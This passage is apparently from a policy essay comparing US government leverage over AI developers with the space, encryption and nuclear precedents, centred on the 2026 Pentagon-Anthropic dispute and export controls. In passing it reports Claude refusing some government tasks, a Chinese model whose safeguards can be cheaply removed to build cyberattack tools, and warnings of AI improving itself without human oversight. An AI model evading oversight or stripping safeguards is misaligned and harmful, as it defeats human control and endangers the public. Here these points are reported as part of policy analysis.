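NASA owned the space shuttle and usually paid its contractors' costs plus a fee. In 2006 it offered SpaceX $278 million and a rival, Rocketplane Kistler, $207 million to develop spacecraft that could carry cargo to the International Space Station. Instead of covering their costs, NASA paid the companies fixed amounts for reaching agreed milestones, such as a design review or a test flight. Some milestones were financial, and when Rocketplane Kistler could not raise enough private money, NASA ended its agreement in 2007 and gave most of the unspent funds to Orbital Sciences. In 2008 NASA ordered 12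 cargo flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion and eight from Orbital for $1.9 billion. The companies owned the spacecraft and could look for other customers.

NASA bought crew flights in much the same way. In 2014 it signed fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion with Boeing and $2.6 billion with SpaceX. Boeing's capsule fell years behind schedule, and because the price was fixed, the company absorbed more than $2 billion in losses.

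These contracts also let NASA set safety standards for the people on board, which the FAA mostly cannot do. NASA required that the estimated chance of losing a crew be no higher than 1 in 270 per mission, and companies that disliked this could decline to bid.

### Buying pictures instead of banning them

When the United States attacked Afghanistan in October 2001, an American company, Space Imaging, was selling the sharpest commercial satellite images. Officials could have used shutter control, but news organisations might have challenged an order in court. Instead, for two months, the Pentagon's mapping agency paid about $1.9 million a month for exclusive rights to the company's images of Afghanistan. New Space Economy, a website about the industry, points out that foreign sellers can defeat such a purchase, just as they can shutter control.

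Officials have since found cheaper ways to restrict access to images. In March 2025 they suspended Ukraine's access to commercial images that the US government had paid for, and restored it within days. In April 2026, during the war with Iran, the imaging company Planet Labs told customers it would indefinitely withhold pictures of Iran and the surrounding region at the government's request.

A company finds it hard to refuse such requests when the government is also its largest customer. DigitalGlobe got roughly 60% of its revenue from the US government in the mid-2010s. It had bought its main American rival, GeoEye, after budget cuts in 2012 threatened GeoEye's most important government contract.

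### Starlink's limits on military use

SpaceX's satellite internet service, Starlink, is the closest thing in space to an AI model with a usage policy. SpaceX states in its standard terms that Starlink is not designed or intended for use with weapons. Ukraine's army began relying on the service after Russia's invasion in 2022. That September, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceX, refused a Ukrainian request to turn on coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet. He later said agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. SpaceX also told the Pentagon it could not keep paying for the service in Ukraine. In February 2023, SpaceX's president said the company had taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces from using Starlink to control drones.

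The Pentagon responded by becoming a customer, and in June 2023 it confirmed that it had a contract with SpaceX for Starlink service in Ukraine. Three months later it signed another for Starshield, a military version of Starlink, so American forces no longer had to rely on a service with consumer terms.

The government could hardly have done without SpaceX. In *Outsourcing the final frontier*, Marcuzzi and Terzi (2026) calculate that SpaceX rockets carried 94% of the mass launched by American companies in 2025, and close to 80% of the world total. They argue that governments avoid restraining a dominant space company because doing so could slow them down against foreign rivals.

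In June 2025, President Trump fell out with Elon Musk over a spending bill and suggested cancelling the government contracts of Musk's companies. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the capsule that took American astronauts to the space station, then withdrew the threat within hours. Officials reviewed SpaceX's contracts and reportedly found most of them too important to cancel. The quarrel was about politics rather than SpaceX's terms of use, and there is no known case of the US government punishing a space company for such terms.

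### Two uses Anthropic would not permit

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's family of models, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could choose a target and fire on it without a human decision.

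That autumn the Pentagon asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do.

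On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is a danger to national security and the second that it is essential.

Anthropic refused. On February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Under Secretary Emil Michael then wrote a four-page memo to justify the designation, calling Anthropic hostile and an unacceptable threat. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei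 that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on a new contract.

### OpenAI's contract

Within hours of Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI said it had agreed to provide its models for the Pentagon's classified systems. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes but said the agreement ruled out mass domestic surveillance and using the models to direct autonomous weapons. The contract set these limits largely by citing existing laws and Pentagon policies. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safeguards, and its security-cleared staff would stay involved. After criticism, the two sides added an explicit ban on intentional surveillance of Americans.

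Amodei told his staff that these safeguards were "safety theater". The important difference was probably who would decide what the limits meant. A contract that forbids what the law already forbids leaves most of that judgement to government lawyers, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even if a use was legal. Still, the Pentagon was evidently willing to sign a contract that mentioned both subjects, so a compromise with Anthropic seems to have been possible.

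### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had used two similar statutes to exclude Anthropic, and a company has to challenge each in a different court. In August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. In September the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington, ruled against Anthropic by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). "Department of War" is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.

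| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law dating from 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might sabotage the product | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential |
| Evidence of a risk | Almost none; Anthropic cannot reach a model once the Pentagon has it | Ample; Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, which had refused some government tasks |
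| Outcome | Designation, ban on contractors and most agencies' bans unlawful | Exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain lawful |

The difference in wording helps explain the results, because an American company that had passed an 18-month security vetting is certainly a "person" but is hard to call an "adversary."

The judges also disagreed about which version of Claude mattered. Lin found that Anthropic could not change or shut down a model on the Pentagon's systems, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers tested each new model before using it. By the time she ruled, government lawyers had stopped claiming that Anthropic might interfere during an operation and argued instead that it might tamper with the next version. At the appeals court's hearing, reported in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas said that AI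 in three months would be "totally different from the AI of today". If so, a clean record with the current model offers limited reassurance. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect, so the worry about future versions applies to every supplier, and the remaining question was whether officials trusted Anthropic.

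Lin's strongest evidence on motive was the order of events. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for about two years without calling them a security risk, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the dispute became public. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. That may explain a decision to stop buying Claude, but it doesn't explain why a company that sells boots to the army should have to stop using it.

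Anthropic's lawyer similarly told the appeals court that the government could simply decline to buy Claude if it did not meet the government's needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Lin agreed that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but held that the wider measures used the state's power over a citizen rather than a customer's power over a seller.

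Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) reported that the government meanwhile argued that her decision did not affect the designation under the other statute. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court in Washington to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel decisions that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote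 on November 20.

Until a court rules otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but it cannot stop contractors from using Claude in unrelated business. Some contractors may drop Claude anyway. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome advise contractors to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely.

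### How much of their revenue comes from the government?

Leung's thesis predicted that AI companies would resist official pressure better than space companies because they depend less on government contracts. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year. In February 2026 the company's sales were running at about $14 billion a year, so the agreement accounted for at most

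$100 million ÷ $14 billion ≈ 0.7%

of its revenue. It could afford to lose that. But it told the California court that the full set of penalties could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", or at least 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. A company suing for relief has reason to choose a high estimate, though the government did not rebut it. Before Lin suspended the penalties on March 26, more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner had switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

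Most of the government's leverage over Anthropic therefore came from its power over other companies, few of which would give up military sales to keep a particular AI model. Officials had used nothing comparable against imaging companies or SpaceX, which they mostly paid for what they wanted.

SpaceX now looks less like the aerospace companies Leung studied. Musk estimated in 2025 that NASA would provide about $1.1 billion, or 7%, of the company's $15.5 billion revenue that year, in addition to revenue from military contracts. According to Marcuzzi and Terzi, 72% of SpaceX's launches in 2025 carried its own Starlink satellites. SpaceX had plenty of other customers, but the government was cautious with it because it could not replace the company's rockets.

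That also helps explain why officials treated Anthropic so differently. Hegseth told the company that the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from", and OpenAI's contract the same week supported his claim. But he may have overestimated how easily the government could do without Anthropic. In April, news reports said that the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using Anthropic's new Mythos model, and senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together on it.

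On the "leverage through purchasing" row of the table of predictions, the nuclear monopoly loses a point because the state is far from the only customer for frontier models. Space scores 0 because officials had strong leverage, as that precedent predicts, but it did not come from Anthropic's dependence on government orders, and by late November it had not made the company give up its two restrictions. Encryption also scores 0. It predicts that private buyers will ignore the government's buying preferences, as they did with the Clipper chip, and Anthropic did keep its private business. But Lin's injunction blocked the ban on contractors after only four weeks, so nobody knows how many customers would have stayed if the ban had remained in force.

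## Does foreign competition loosen controls on AI as it did for encryption and satellites?

When the Pentagon could not get the terms it wanted from Anthropic, it signed with OpenAI. Foreign customers who lose access to American AI can also switch to capable models that Chinese developers publish for anyone to download. American encryption and satellite companies repeatedly pointed to foreign rivals when they asked for looser export rules.

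An export control keeps a product from foreign buyers only while they can't get an equivalent elsewhere. As equivalents appear, the control protects less and costs American companies more sales, because customers who used to accept a weaker American version, or wait for a licence, now buy from a rival. Eventually the industry's complaints and officials' own doubts lead the government to relax the control.

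Suppose 100 foreign banks want strong encryption that American companies may not export. If no foreign company sells it, 80 banks buy the weak export version and 20 buy nothing. The control keeps strong encryption from all 100 banks, and American companies lose 20 sales. If a foreign company then sells strong encryption to 70 of the banks, the control keeps it from only 30, and American companies lose at least 70 sales.

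Foreign competition explains a change in policy only if equivalent foreign products exist, American companies lose sales because of the control, and officials relax the control for that reason. For both encryption and satellites, the evidence is weaker for each successive condition.

### Counting foreign encryption products

In 1993 an American security company, Trusted Information Systems, began surveying encryption products around the world. By December 1997 it had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the survey and listed 805 from 35 countries, led by Britain with 139 and Germany with 104. At least 167 of the 805 used ciphers stronger than DES.

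They posted a call for information on internet mailing lists, read trade magazines and searched the web. They had little time and looked mainly for new products, so the total may include some that were no longer on sale. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work.

A product count is a poor measure of competition, as the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) had already shown with an earlier version of the survey. Trusted Information Systems had brochures for more than 800 products but had obtained fewer than 10% of the products themselves. The council's experts found serious weaknesses just by reading the brochures. For example, a Danish product used DES but made its key from eight typed characters. A user who typed only lower-case letters had

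26⁸ ≈ 209 billion possible keys

which is fewer than the 1.1 trillion of the 40-bit keys that American companies could already export. The experts did not think American stand-alone products were any better on average, though.

Most customers wanted encryption built into a program they already used, such as a browser or a spreadsheet. American companies had almost no foreign competition in selling such programs. In January 1996 the Commerce Department and the NSA reported finding no foreign general-purpose software with encryption.

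Two years later there was at least one serious rival. The German company Brokat got into internet banking software by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market, though encryption brought in at most a tenth of its revenue. A presidential advisory committee, in a 1998 report that Hoffman and colleagues reprinted, saw Brokat as a warning that the controls could make American companies lose whole lines of business. Brokat is the best evidence that the competition was real, stronger than the 805 products.

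### How much did the encryption controls cost?

Estimates of the cost varied enormously. The National Research Council collected these:

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| National Computer Security Association | Known losses in 1993 | $160 million |
| Business Software Alliance | Revenue at risk in 1993 | $6–9 billion |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | Encryption sales that could be affected in 2000 | $3–6 billion |
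| Computer Systems Policy Project | Sales of related computer systems that could be affected in 2000 | $30–60 billion |

The highest figure is 375 times the lowest. The council could not estimate the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100, and gave a minimum of a few hundred million dollars a year.

Much of the disagreement about losses from export rules was over what to count. People bought the program Lotus Notes to collaborate in groups, but it would not have sold without encryption. The loss from a blocked sale could therefore be the price of the whole program or only the value of the encryption. Companies also could not count the customers who expected trouble with a licence and so never approached them.

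Reason's *Confronting a Crisis* still repeated the largest figure, saying that the controls could cost "as much as $60 billion in lost sales". The Computer Systems Policy Project had described that sum as potential exposure, which is not a forecast of lost sales.

It is unclear how much any of this influenced officials. Congress heard the results of the 1999 survey in June, three months before Gore announced the new policy, and George Washington University's *Survey of World Wide Availability of Cryptographic Products* says the work "arguably" led to changes in the rules. But in 2001, after the main relaxation, the U.S. Department of Commerce still said that encryption controls "can be very effective", because a small group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography and the countries catching up were mostly friendly. Officials evidently did not believe that foreign products had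 made the controls useless. The cost to American companies and the pressure it created in Congress better explain the change.

### Where the 83% figure comes from

Writers on space often say that the American share of the commercial satellite market fell from 83% to 50% after satellites went back on the Munitions List in 1999. New Space Economy's *The ITAR Trap* dates the fall to 2008 and cites The Economist. The Economist's article, which Isegoria's *Earthbound* (2008) reproduces, credits The Space Review.

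The figures come from Ryan Zelnio's January 2006 essay in The Space Review, *The effects of export control on the space industry*, so the fall he described happened at least two years earlier than New Space Economy suggests. Zelnio thought the export rules had played a significant part but wrote that the decline "cannot be blamed entirely" on them. He also mentioned a slump in telecommunications, and foreign governments that part-owned satellite operators and bought satellites for political reasons. New Space Economy repeats the numbers without these qualifications.

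Other measures give different results. Mowry (2000), in *Common Ground*, counted contracts for geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator. Via Satellite's *Study* (2007) reported a research firm's count of orders for commercial communications satellites. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014) used manufacturing revenue, as did the industry figures in SpaceNews and Hoffner's essay on "ITAR-free" satellites.

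| Measure | American share |
|---|---|
| Geostationary contracts | 75% in 1995–1999, 38% in the first seven months of 2000 |
| Communications satellite orders | 75% in 2004, 63% in 2005, 40% in 2006 |
| Manufacturing revenue | 63% in 1996–1998, 41% in 2002–2005, 29% in 2008, 69% in 2013 |

The strict rules applied from 2000 through 2013, so they can't by themselves explain why the American share of orders was low in 2000, high in 2004 and low again in 2006. The market was also small. Foreign manufacturers won three orders in 2004, a quarter of the total, so each of the roughly 12 orders worldwide that year accounted for about 8 percentage points.

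Hoffner points out another problem with the revenue figures. Companies record the revenue when a satellite is launched, often three years or more after the order. Much of the high American revenue of 1996–1998 came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s, when satellites were also on the Munitions List. Hoffner blames much of the later fall on the collapse of the dot-com boom, which bankrupted the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar. Via Satellite (2008) added that American companies had been sending manufacturing work abroad.

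### Satellite sales that the rules did cost

The satellite rules still did some harm. Zelnio's essay in The Space Review lists customers who went elsewhere. Chinese operators bought no satellites subject to American export rules after 1999, and placed more than six orders with European and Israeli manufacturers instead. In 2003 Arabsat, an Arab satellite operator, passed over its usual American supplier, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export approval would delay delivery. Zelnio put the total loss at between $2.5 billion and $6 billion.

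The government surveyed companies twice, and the first survey produced the estimate of $2.35 billion in lost foreign sales between 2003 and 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2007) noted that officials had denied less than 1% of licence applications, and that slow processing caused most of the losses. A customer might prefer a European satellite even if the American one was almost certain to get its licence.

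For the second survey, the bureau collected answers from 3,780 organisations, which were legally required to respond. Of these, 995 had exported space products or services under the controls between 2009 and 2012, and 35% of those exporters said they had lost sales, which they estimated at between $988 million and $2 billion in total. In the same survey, 223 organisations also complained that the rules had encouraged foreign companies to offer "ITAR-free" products. One company refused to sell magnets to a Canadian satellite supplier because it could not work out whether they were controlled.

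Companies reported losing about $588 million a year in the first survey and between $247 million and $500 million a year in the second, even though the second reached many more companies. These figures are self-reported, but losses do not seem to have been rising when Congress agreed to relax the rules. The industry had been asking for that for more than 15 years, according to *Export Control Reform*, by its trade association, SIA. European companies had been advertising ITAR-free satellites since 2002, so if foreign competition caused the 2014 reform, it took about 12 years.

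The imaging rule of 2020 is much stronger evidence for the mechanism, because NOAA wrote foreign availability into the regulation itself.

### How close are Chinese AI models?

In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a joint report on Chinese open-weight models. They announced it in the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

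According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American developer reported in September that the newest model from the Chinese company Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools by itself about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can download Zhipu's model, and removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing.

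The chairmen conclude that in areas such as cybersecurity Chinese models are no longer "safely six months behind". Five months is not much less than six, and the comparison covers only one ability. But even if the lag held steady at five months, an export control on an American model could keep its abilities from foreigners for less than half a year, whereas the government restricted encryption for more than two decades.

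American companies already use Chinese models heavily. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families and thinks it would need six months to replace one model built into a larger system. Neither company has paid the Chinese developers anything, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American businesses use Chinese models.

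*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) uses data from OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of its traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. OpenRouter's customers are probably not typical, since a large company that has settled on one American model can buy it directly from the developer.

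Brokat won customers because American law kept them from buying a better American product, whereas Airbnb and DoorDash could buy any American model on the market and chose Chinese ones because they were cheap and easy to adapt. Looser export rules would not have changed that choice. The chairmen therefore want the United States to develop competitive open-weight models of its own and to keep Chinese ones out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

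### Did competition end the June order?

Foreign developers saw an opportunity in the June 2026 letter to Anthropic. Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the next day and promised access without borders. Sakana, a Japanese company, advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say none of this was a coincidence. They are probably right about the advertising, but Z.ai can't have built a model in a day, and it may have already planned to release it that week.

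Critics in the United States repeated the foreign-availability argument almost word for word. Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a policy institute, wrote that Chinese systems would probably match Fable 5 within months, often had fewer safeguards, and were beyond American export controls. Stratfor warned on June 30 that the new limits could "hand Chinese rivals a victory". OpenAI objected to the government's control over who could use GPT-5.6, saying it should not become "the long-term default".

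No official is publicly known to have cited foreign competition as a reason for lifting the order. Fox Business reported that the Commerce Department lifted it after reviewing the national security concerns and after Anthropic had worked with the government.

The order in which the models returned suggests that officials were not worried about losing customers to China. If they had been, they would have lifted the controls on Fable 5 first, because it was the model on general sale. They did so first for Mythos 5, and only for a short list of American organisations that had never been likely to switch to a Chinese supplier. Fable 5 came back only after Anthropic had built its new filter and made its promises to the government. There was also no evidence in June that any Chinese model equalled Fable 5, so the first condition for foreign competition to loosen controls was missing.

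Competition might still explain how quickly the order ended. If Anthropic was right that weaker models could do the same things, the filter fixed a fairly small problem, and officials could have accepted it because they wanted to lift the order. On the public evidence, though, the repaired safeguard and Anthropic's promises explain the end of the order better than foreign competition does.

Encryption and space therefore both score 0 for this episode on the "direction over time" row, and the nuclear monopoly loses a point because the control lasted 18 days.

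### Chips are harder to copy than code

The strongest reason to doubt that AI will follow encryption, as Vermeer's comparison of traits suggested, is that people cannot copy chips the way they copy code. The National Research Council drew the same distinction in 1996, writing that officials could control encryption hardware much as they controlled ordinary munitions, but could not control software the same way.

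Cold War controls on computers lasted far longer than controls on encryption software. From 1949 the United States and its allies coordinated export restrictions through a committee, CoCom, which kept advanced computers from the Soviet bloc for 45 years. Galeev and Sastry judge in *The Cold War History of Export Controls* that CoCom worked, despite extensive smuggling. Because Soviet ministries competed for the same machines, they wasted much of what they obtained. The Soviet Union also never produced computers that could win customers in the West, so American companies had no Soviet rival to complain about.

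China is a much stronger competitor. Galeev and Sastry point out that it sells technology around the world, recruits foreign engineers and can retaliate by withholding rare earth minerals. They add that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC may already have made millions of controlled chips for the Chinese company Huawei. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the gap between American and Chinese models narrowed during three years of chip controls. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so this does not show that they failed.

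The mechanism also does badly at predicting when the government relaxed its chip rules, because it loosened them before China had an equivalent product. In January 2026 officials began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, although it was better than any chip Chinese companies could buy at home. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Beijing then discouraged its laboratories from buying the H200 so that they would use Chinese chips.

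Rivalry with China can also lead officials to tighten controls as foreign products improve. The House chairmen believe that much of China's apparent progress comes from distilling American models, which means training on their answers, and say that major Chinese companies used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect those answers. If so, a better Chinese model is a reason to restrict access to American models, because the restriction would slow the development of the next one. Officials could not make this argument about encryption, since the British and German companies in the 1999 survey did not need American products to build their own.

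### Separating competition from rivalry

Competition and rivalry can operate at the same time, and a single decision will seldom show which was stronger. Some comparisons would help:

- **Matched and unmatched abilities.** If competition matters, officials should drop a control on an ability soon after a foreign model equals it, and keep controls on abilities that no foreign model has. If rivalry matters more, they should add controls as the foreign model gets close.
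- **Countries other than China.** Officials have little reason to treat Brazil or Indonesia as military rivals, but American and Chinese companies compete for customers there. Looser rules for such countries would point to competition.
- **Customers who lost access.** In June 2026 Anthropic's foreign customers lost Fable 5, while foreign customers of other American developers kept the models they already had. If Anthropic's customers moved to Chinese models in larger numbers and stayed there, that would be good evidence that the control itself cost sales. Nobody has published such a comparison.
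- **Official reasons.** NOAA named the foreign radar images that had overtaken American ones when it rewrote its imaging rule. A Commerce Department rule that named a Chinese model in the same way would be hard to explain by anything but foreign availability.

For chips, the evidence from other countries favours rivalry as the explanation. The November 2026 rule tightened licensing for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries. Models don't provide a similar test yet, because the government had withdrawn both of its export controls on them by early December 2026.

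## What does the nuclear comparison explain better?

Nearly every episode so far has counted against the comparison with the nuclear monopoly of 1946, mainly because private companies own frontier models and sell them to the public. But a defender of the comparison can point to four features of American AI policy that encryption and commercial space seem to explain poorly. Frontier AI depends on scarce equipment, the government reviews models in secret before release, people fear harm on a much larger scale, and officials controlled AI more heavily in 2026 than in 2023.

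### Equipment that officials can count

Rivals can steal nuclear secrets or rediscover them on their own, and a government cannot take a secret back. According to Vermeer, efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons have therefore focused on things officials can monitor: bomb material, test explosions and delivery systems. Vermeer adds that the nuclear model would be much less relevant to AI if AI had nothing comparable to monitor.

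The nuclear comparison seems to explain the treatment of advanced chips better, and the government's record supports this. By December 2026 officials had withdrawn their export controls on model weights and on Anthropic's two models, but the 2022 chip controls remained in place and had expanded. The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres also sets its limit by quantity, as nuclear rules do for bomb material.

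But chips are harder to police than uranium. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that nuclear plants are visible and serve a narrow purpose, whereas civilian and military AI systems are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets. Governments also hold a much smaller share of AI technology than of nuclear technology. In 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024).

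Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, rejects the comparison entirely. His chips run video games and medical imaging, and he recommends them to his family, but he "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody", according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Huang has an obvious interest in selling more chips, but an American company can buy any number of them for a data centre in the United States without a federal licence, which has never been true of enriched uranium. The equipment argument explains why officials focus export rules on chips, but the Cold War controls on computers explain that just as well.

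### Secrecy and fear

The classified test and unpublished rules of the June 2026 review have no counterpart in launch licensing. They are closer to the old encryption controls, which let officials refuse an export on very general grounds.

*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues that AI is on "the same structural path" as nuclear technology, towards a classified track separate from the commercial one. It also cites the internet, where the government runs classified networks alongside a public network that private companies built. A classified track can therefore coexist with a largely free commercial market. Nuclear secrecy went much further because it covered whatever private scientists discovered on their own, whereas the 2026 review did not forbid developers to publish their research.

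Warnings about AI resemble warnings about nuclear weapons. Hundreds of experts signed a statement that gave controlling AI the same priority as preventing nuclear war, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich recounts in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* In June 2026 Anthropic warned that its systems might soon be able to improve themselves without human oversight, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Officials cited chemical and biological weapons when they imposed controls on model weights in 2025. Vermeer judges that the national security risks from spreading encryption were "likely smaller in scale" than the risks people now consider for AI.

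The Cairo Review argues that developers who describe their products this way make the case for state control of them. That may prove right, but officials acted much more mildly in 2026 than the warnings would suggest. The Commerce Department let Fable 5 back on general sale after 18 days, in return for a better filter and some promises. Officials would be unlikely to have accepted those terms if they had thought of the model as a weapon of mass destruction.

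### Did control grow heavier?

On balance, the federal government controlled AI more heavily in 2026 than in late 2023. Late that year, it required reports on the largest training runs and restricted chip exports to China. It later dropped the reporting requirement and let Chinese buyers apply for better chips, but in 2026 it forced two models off the market, persuaded OpenAI to delay a launch and asked laboratories to pause code-breaking research.

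Encryption controls loosened between 1996 and 2000, but officials had spent much of the previous two decades looking for new ways to restrict encryption, up to the Clipper chip in 1993. Nuclear history after 1946 doesn't fit a rising trend either, because control was heaviest at the start and then loosened. The 2024 forecasts of "soft nationalization" matched the rise in government control of AI better than any of the three precedents.

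### The Atomic Energy Act of 1954

By 1954 the Cold War fears behind the nuclear monopoly were giving Congress a reason to relax it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) explains that officials worried about falling behind Britain and the Soviet Union in civilian nuclear power. One member of the Atomic Energy Commission warned that if the Soviet Union won the "nuclear power race", countries short of energy would drift towards it. Companies told Congress in 1953 that they could make no progress without access to secret data. President Eisenhower argued in February 1954 that the "enterprise, initiative, and competitive spirit" of private firms would bring the most progress at the least public cost, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Eisenhower's Atomic Power for Peace*. Foreign competition helped to loosen nuclear controls too, although the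 government worried more about losing prestige and influence than about losing sales.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* let private companies build, own and run reactors under federal licence. A commercial licence lasted up to 40 years and could be renewed. The Atomic Energy Commission could not license a company that foreigners owned or controlled, and it had to refuse any applicant if it thought that granting the licence would harm national defence or public safety.

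The Commission licensed reactors in two steps. A company first submitted a safety analysis of its planned reactor, and the Commission issued a construction permit if it found "reasonable assurance" that the plant could run without undue risk. Once the company had built the plant and shown that it met the safety requirements, the Commission licensed it to load fuel and start operating. Walker and Wellock note that the Commission judged each application separately because engineers did not yet know enough to write universal standards.

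The government gave up much less control over fuel and knowledge:

- It kept title to all enriched uranium and plutonium, and lent fuel to licensed companies on terms meant to stop anyone from making a weapon with it. Government title lasted until 1964, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Atomic Energy Act*.
- Restricted data stayed secret until the Commission declassified them. The test for declassifying became whether publication posed an "undue risk", and companies could get access to more of the data.
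- Private citizens still could not make or own an atomic weapon.
- If Congress declared war or a national emergency, the Commission could suspend licences, take back fuel and run private reactors itself, with compensation for the owners.

Companies needed some persuading to build reactors. In January 1955 the Commission offered to do research for them in its laboratories, subsidise some of their own research, and waive its fuel charges for seven years. By August five power companies had announced plans for reactors, which pleasantly surprised the Commission.

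The Commission now had to make weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it. Walker and Wellock argue that these duties were incompatible, and that the Commission gradually lost credibility because it gave safety regulation low priority. In 1956, for example, it approved construction of an experimental type of reactor on Lake Erie even though its own panel of safety experts had reservations.

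### Is 1954 the fairer comparison?

The National Interest's *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (2025) recommends the 1954 act as a model for AI because it combined private commerce with a single federal regulator. The act resembles American AI policy in 2026 more closely than the earlier government monopoly does, but commercial space resembles it in many of the same ways.

| | Nuclear power after 1954 | Commercial space | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
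|---|---|---|---|
| Plant or product | Private | Private | Private |
| Scarce material | The government owned the fuel until 1964 | Companies own their hardware | Companies own their chips |
| Permission at home | Compulsory construction permit and operating licence | Compulsory launch or imaging licence | Officially voluntary review |
| New private discoveries | Secret by default in the areas the act listed | Not secret by default | Not secret by default |
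| Emergency powers | Officials could take over a reactor | Officials can halt a launch or limit imaging | Officials halted two models with an export letter |

Civilian nuclear power and commercial space differ in who owns the scarce material, whether new discoveries are secret, and whether officials can seize a plant and run it. AI was closer to space on the first two, and nothing the government did in 2026 amounted to seizing a plant. Defense Secretary Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude, which would have been a step toward the nuclear model, but he did not carry out the threat.

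The 1954 act also relied on separating civilian reactors from weapons. A licensed company had fuel and a reactor, and its licence terms were meant to keep it from turning the fuel into a bomb. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had no such separation, because they were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Röhrlich warns against drawing this contrast too sharply. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons centred on disagreements about where peaceful use ended, which governments settled through long negotiation.

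The scoring rule doesn't allow anyone to replace the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 with the 1954 act now that the results are known, but someone could fairly use the 1954 act to predict what happens after 2026. That prediction would include a compulsory federal licence to build or run the largest models, a bar on foreign-controlled developers and a category of AI research that is secret by law. Of these three, the space precedent supports predicting only the licence.

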